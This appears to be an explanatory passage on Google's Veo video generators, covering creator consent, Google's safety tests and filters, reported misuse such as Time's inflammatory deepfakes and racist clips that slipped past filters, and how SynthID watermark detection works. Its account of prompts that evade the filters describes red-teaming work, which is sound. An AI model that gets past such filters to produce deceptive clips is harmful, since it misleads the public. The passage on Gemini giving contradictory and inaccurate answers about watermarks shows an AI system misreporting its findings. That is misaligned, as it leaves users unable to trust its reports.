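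Granting a licence isn't the same as giving informed consent, whatever the courts decide. Melissa Hunter, who runs a consulting firm for family video makers, started a channel with her eight-year-old son in 2012, when nothing like Veo existed. She has since made the videos private but worries that Google trained on them.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of YouTube videos and publishers' content for AI. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* explained that one of the Commission's concerns is that creators must let Google train AI on their videos without payment, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on them. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation", according to The Current. The Commission has apparently not announced an outcome.

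Paying creators and asking them first both seem feasible. Aaron de Azevedo, who runs 20 YouTube channels, told The Star he shared 30 terabytes of footage with an AI company for roughly $9,000. YouTube's help page *Your content & third-party training* explains that creators can choose which outside companies may train on their videos, but YouTube offers no such choice for Google.

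## Safety tests, filters and watermarks against misuse

Collins and Eck dealt with safety in a few sentences at the end of the May 2024 post. They wrote that Google had been "conducting safety tests, applying filters, setting guardrails" and that every video Veo made on VideoFX would carry a SynthID watermark. They didn't explain what the tests covered or what the filters blocked.

Google later gave much more detail in *Imagen 3* and in its technical report on Veo 2, though these are only a rough guide to how it tested the first Veo.

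### From training data to release

The Imagen 3 Team removed violent, unsafe and low-quality images from the training data, and Google filtered out unsafe captions and personal information for both models. In products, one set of filters checks users' prompts and another checks the model's output. Collins and Eck didn't define "guardrails", but the word probably covers these filters and Google's rules for users.

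Before release, Google tests a model in four ways:

- The developers run automated checks during training. Their classifier looks at a caption and a picture together, because two harmless things can be harmful in combination. Google's example is the caption "image of a pig" attached to a picture of someone from a marginalised group.
- A separate team runs "assurance evaluations" with test prompts that it keeps away from the developers, so that nobody can tune the model to pass them.
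- Specialists and recruited participants carry out red teaming throughout development.
- Outside experts from universities, civil society and companies design their own tests and write their own reports. Google pays them.

The results then go to DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council. Google didn't summarise what the outside experts found in either model.

### One request for a fake news clip

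Suppose someone asks a version of Veo that generates sound to make an eight-second clip of a TV reporter outside a polling station, announcing that a fire has closed it. The table shows, step by step, how Google's safeguards might handle the request. The entries are inferences from Google's descriptions of each step, since it hasn't published results for a case like this.

| Step | What it can stop | What it misses |
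|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Some violent or sexual material that the model never learned to make | Reporters and polling stations, which are ordinary footage |
| Checking the prompt | A request that names a politician or admits to a deceptive purpose | A neutral description of the scene |
| Checking the finished clip | Gore, nudity, perhaps a famous face | An invented reporter saying something false |
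| Adding SynthID | Nothing yet, but people can later trace the clip to Google's AI | Viewers who never check |
| Enforcing the rules for users | Further clips from the same account | Copies already in circulation |

This clip is hard to filter because nothing in it is objectionable in itself. A director making a political thriller might want the same eight seconds. The harm comes when someone posts the clip on election day as real news, after Google's filters have already run. Google could refuse every request that looks like news, but it also wants Veo to do what users ask. The Veo 2 report points out that a model that refused everything would break no rules but would be useless.

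Red teamers and outside experts never see this request. They can help only if they tried something similar before launch and Google adjusted its filters as a result.

### What Google's own tests found

The developers of Imagen 3 found that it broke content rules no more often than Imagen 2. A separate team counted fewer violations in total, with no policy area clearly worse. But the developers published no absolute rates, so the violation rate could have fallen from 40% to 39% or from 2% to 1%, a large difference for a product with millions of users.

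The team gave figures for how the model depicts people. It used prompts that ask for a person without specifying what kind, and measured the share of prompts for which every image showed the same perceived gender. That share fell from 50.00% with Imagen 2 to 15.48% with Imagen 3. The equivalent figures for skin tone and age fell by less. In another test, with 140 professions, 59% of Imagen 3's images showed people in the lightest group of skin tones, down from 71%. These improvements reduce stereotypes in ordinary use but do not affect deliberate deception.

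The team tested whether Imagen 3 could aid fraud by producing things like fake login pages, credentials and signatures. They found no dangerous capability "compared to existing affordances for malicious actors", such as other image generators or a web search. A model could therefore pass even if it was useful to fraudsters, as long as it was no more useful than what they already had.

Google used a similar comparison for Veo 2. It reported low violation rates in every category with the filters on, but again gave no numbers. It also found that the image-to-video model, which animates a picture supplied by the user, could make "quite good deepfakes". It said these were worse than those from dedicated deepfake tools and much harder to control, especially in what the person says.

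These two findings are compatible, because violation tests measure how often forbidden material gets past the filters, while the deepfake finding is about what the model can do. Google didn't say whether the filters were on when it made the deepfakes. It tested text prompts with a prepared set of hostile requests, but did only "exploratory red teaming" for pictures because it understood the possible harms less well. The reassuring result is therefore weakest for picture input, the feature that could make deepfakes.

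The comparison with dedicated tools is more reassuring if quality is what limits would-be deceivers, because Veo 2 then gave them little that they couldn't already get elsewhere in a better form. But if the effort of making fakes is what holds them back, an easy product from Google could help them a lot, even if its fakes were slightly worse. Effort seems the more likely obstacle to casual misuse, where the clip doesn't need to survive close inspection.

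In its report on Veo 3, Google repeated the deepfake finding almost word for word, including the remark about speech, although Veo 3 could now generate dialogue. Google had improved the testing in one respect, by using large sets of hostile prompts for picture inputs too, and it listed deepfakes among the areas it tested. It found violations and fixed "specific issues" before launch, but didn't name them. Google also dropped the claim of low violation rates and no longer mentioned outside experts. It announced four forms of evaluation but described only three, which could be an editing slip or a real change in the testing.

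### Misuse after wider release

Andrew Chow and Billy Perrigo of Time magazine tested Veo 3 within two weeks of its release and published the results in June 2025 in *Google's New AI Tool Generates Convincing Deepfakes of Riots, Conflict, and Election Fraud*. They asked for scenes that could inflame people if someone passed them off as news. Veo 3 produced videos of a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple, Chinese researchers handling a bat in a laboratory, an election worker shredding ballots, and Palestinians gratefully accepting American aid in Gaza.

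They also tested Veo 3 with a real event. A car had just driven into a crowd in Liverpool, and the police had quickly announced that the driver was white, to head off rumours. Veo 3 made a video of a similar scene in which police arrest a driver with brown skin.

The model did block many prompts about migrants or violence. It generally would not show recognisable public figures such as Donald Trump, and it rejected a request for a fictional hurricane because viewers might think it was real and panic. The filters therefore worked fairly well on famous people and some disasters but poorly on anonymous people in a plausible setting, which is roughly what one would expect from the polling station example.

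Google replied that it was committed to responsible development and had clear policies on the use of its tools. It pointed out that Veo 3's videos had always carried SynthID, and said it was working on a public detector. After Time's questions, it also began adding a visible watermark, though Chow and Perrigo noted that this was small and easy to crop out.

All of the clips had noticeable errors, which fits Google's claim that small mistakes mark Veo 3's videos as fake. But experts told Time that such videos could still fuel unrest if people shared them with misleading captions during breaking news. In its report, Google considers whether a careful viewer could spot the fake, but most people scrolling through a feed don't watch that closely.

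A case from the same month supports the experts. Annie Lab's *False* (2025) describes an eight-second clip in which a TV reporter covers heavy rain in Mexico City and a motorcyclist falls into a flooded pothole. The clip went viral, and people took it for real news even though it had the Veo logo in the corner and SynthID in its pixels. Two months later, Tariq's *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* (2025) examined fake protest footage on Instagram and Facebook, some of which also had the Veo logo. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found Google's watermark in a fake video of voters on the street.

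The campaign group Media Matters found racist Veo 3 clips with many views on TikTok, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok is being flooded with racist AI videos*. Google's rules ban such material, but the prompts were vague, and the filters missed racist tropes that used monkeys in place of people. TikTok had banned more than half of the accounts that posted the clips before Media Matters published its findings, and later removed the rest.

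These cases show that misuse happened, but not how common it was. Nobody has published the share of Veo videos that deceive people. Fact-checkers can most easily trace a clip to Veo when the logo or the watermark is intact, so their cases probably under-represent people who removed them.

### How SynthID marks a video

SynthID adds a pattern of pixel changes too faint for people to notice to every video frame, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). An eight-second clip at 24 frames a second therefore has 192 marked frames, and cutting it in half still leaves 96 in each part.

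The fullest technical account, *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), concerns still images and describes two neural networks. An encoder adds the watermark after a model has generated the image, so it works with any model, and a decoder later checks images for it. The watermark can also carry a short code that Google can use to tell models or customers apart.

The decoder gives each image a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a watermark. To do this, Gowal and colleagues compare the score with those of images that they know to be unmarked. For a new image x, they calculate

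p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of unmarked images in the comparison. If n is 9,999 and four of them score as high as x, then p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. Announcing a watermark only when p is 0.1% or less keeps the rate of false alarms to at most 0.1%. A matching calculation compares x with images that do have the watermark. If x could plausibly belong to either group, the system can decline to answer.

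Gowal and colleagues tested a version of the watermarking system for outside partners on 10,000 photographs with 30 common kinds of edit, including added noise, colour changes and overlays. With false alarms held to 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks on average. It still found 99.72% when they applied each edit at its harshest setting, compared with 83.37% for the best rival method. It found 98.06% in the hardest test, which combined harsh edits.

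These results are excellent, but they come from Google and cover ordinary editing of still images. They don't measure how well the mark survives in video or against deliberate attempts to remove it. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Tools advertised as removing SynthID already exist, according to EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union.

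There is some evidence from real use. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that a fake hospital image of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms in July 2026, partly as screenshots, and still carried the watermark. That was also a still image.

### What a detector's result means

A detected watermark is strong evidence that AI from Google or one of its partners made or edited the file. A genuine photograph retouched with Google's AI can also carry the mark, so the event in a watermarked picture may be real.

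False alarms also happen. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people now make a million checks a day. At that volume, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 500 false alarms a day if half the files were unmarked. Google's documents for the public detector give no accuracy figures, so the real rate could be much lower.

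Checking for the watermark through the Gemini chatbot has caused further problems. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI and later denied them. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, got contradictory answers about one video file within the same chat. The watermark may not be at fault in such cases, because Gemini combines the decoder's result with its own reasoning. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes uploading an AI-generated picture of two politicians with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified it as artificial, but then claimed it was based on a real photograph, which Novak could not find.

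A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. The clip may be real, but it may also come from a model without SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. For example, if 50 of a fact-checker's 100 suspicious clips are fake and tools with SynthID made 20 of the fakes (invented numbers), a perfect detector finds those 20. Of the 80 clips without a detected watermark, 30 are fake, so a negative result lowers the chance that a clip is fake only from 50% to 37.5%. Novak got a negative result for a fake picture from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, though the website carried a warning that a company outside the scheme might have made the picture.

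### Detection in late 2026

At first, only Google and a few others could check for the watermark. Google announced its SynthID Detector website in May 2025 but limited it to journalists, media professionals and researchers. The public could check images in the Gemini app from November 2025 and videos from December, so ordinary viewers apparently had no way to check a Veo video for the watermark until about 19 months after Google announced Veo.

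On 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that the detector was open to everyone. Users have to log in with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account, and daily limits apply. For video and audio, the website marks the segments where it finds a watermark.

According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the detector covers files from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and will soon cover files from Apple. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also names the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs as a partner. Finding no watermark is therefore more informative than it was when only Google used SynthID, but someone who wants to deceive can still choose a tool that doesn't use it.

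Google and OpenAI combine the SynthID watermark with a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard lets software or a camera attach a signed record, called Content Credentials, that describes where a file came from and how it has been edited. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is stored alongside the picture rather than in its pixels, so a screenshot loses it, while SynthID usually survives. InfoQ (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the two systems "reinforce each other" for this reason.

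Unlike SynthID, C2PA can also provide evidence that a video is genuine, because cameras can attach the record too. Google has been adding the feature to its Pixel phones. A real video of a polling station fire could then come with a record of the phone that filmed it. But as Gowal and colleagues point out, files often lose this information by accident, so a video without a record isn't necessarily fake.
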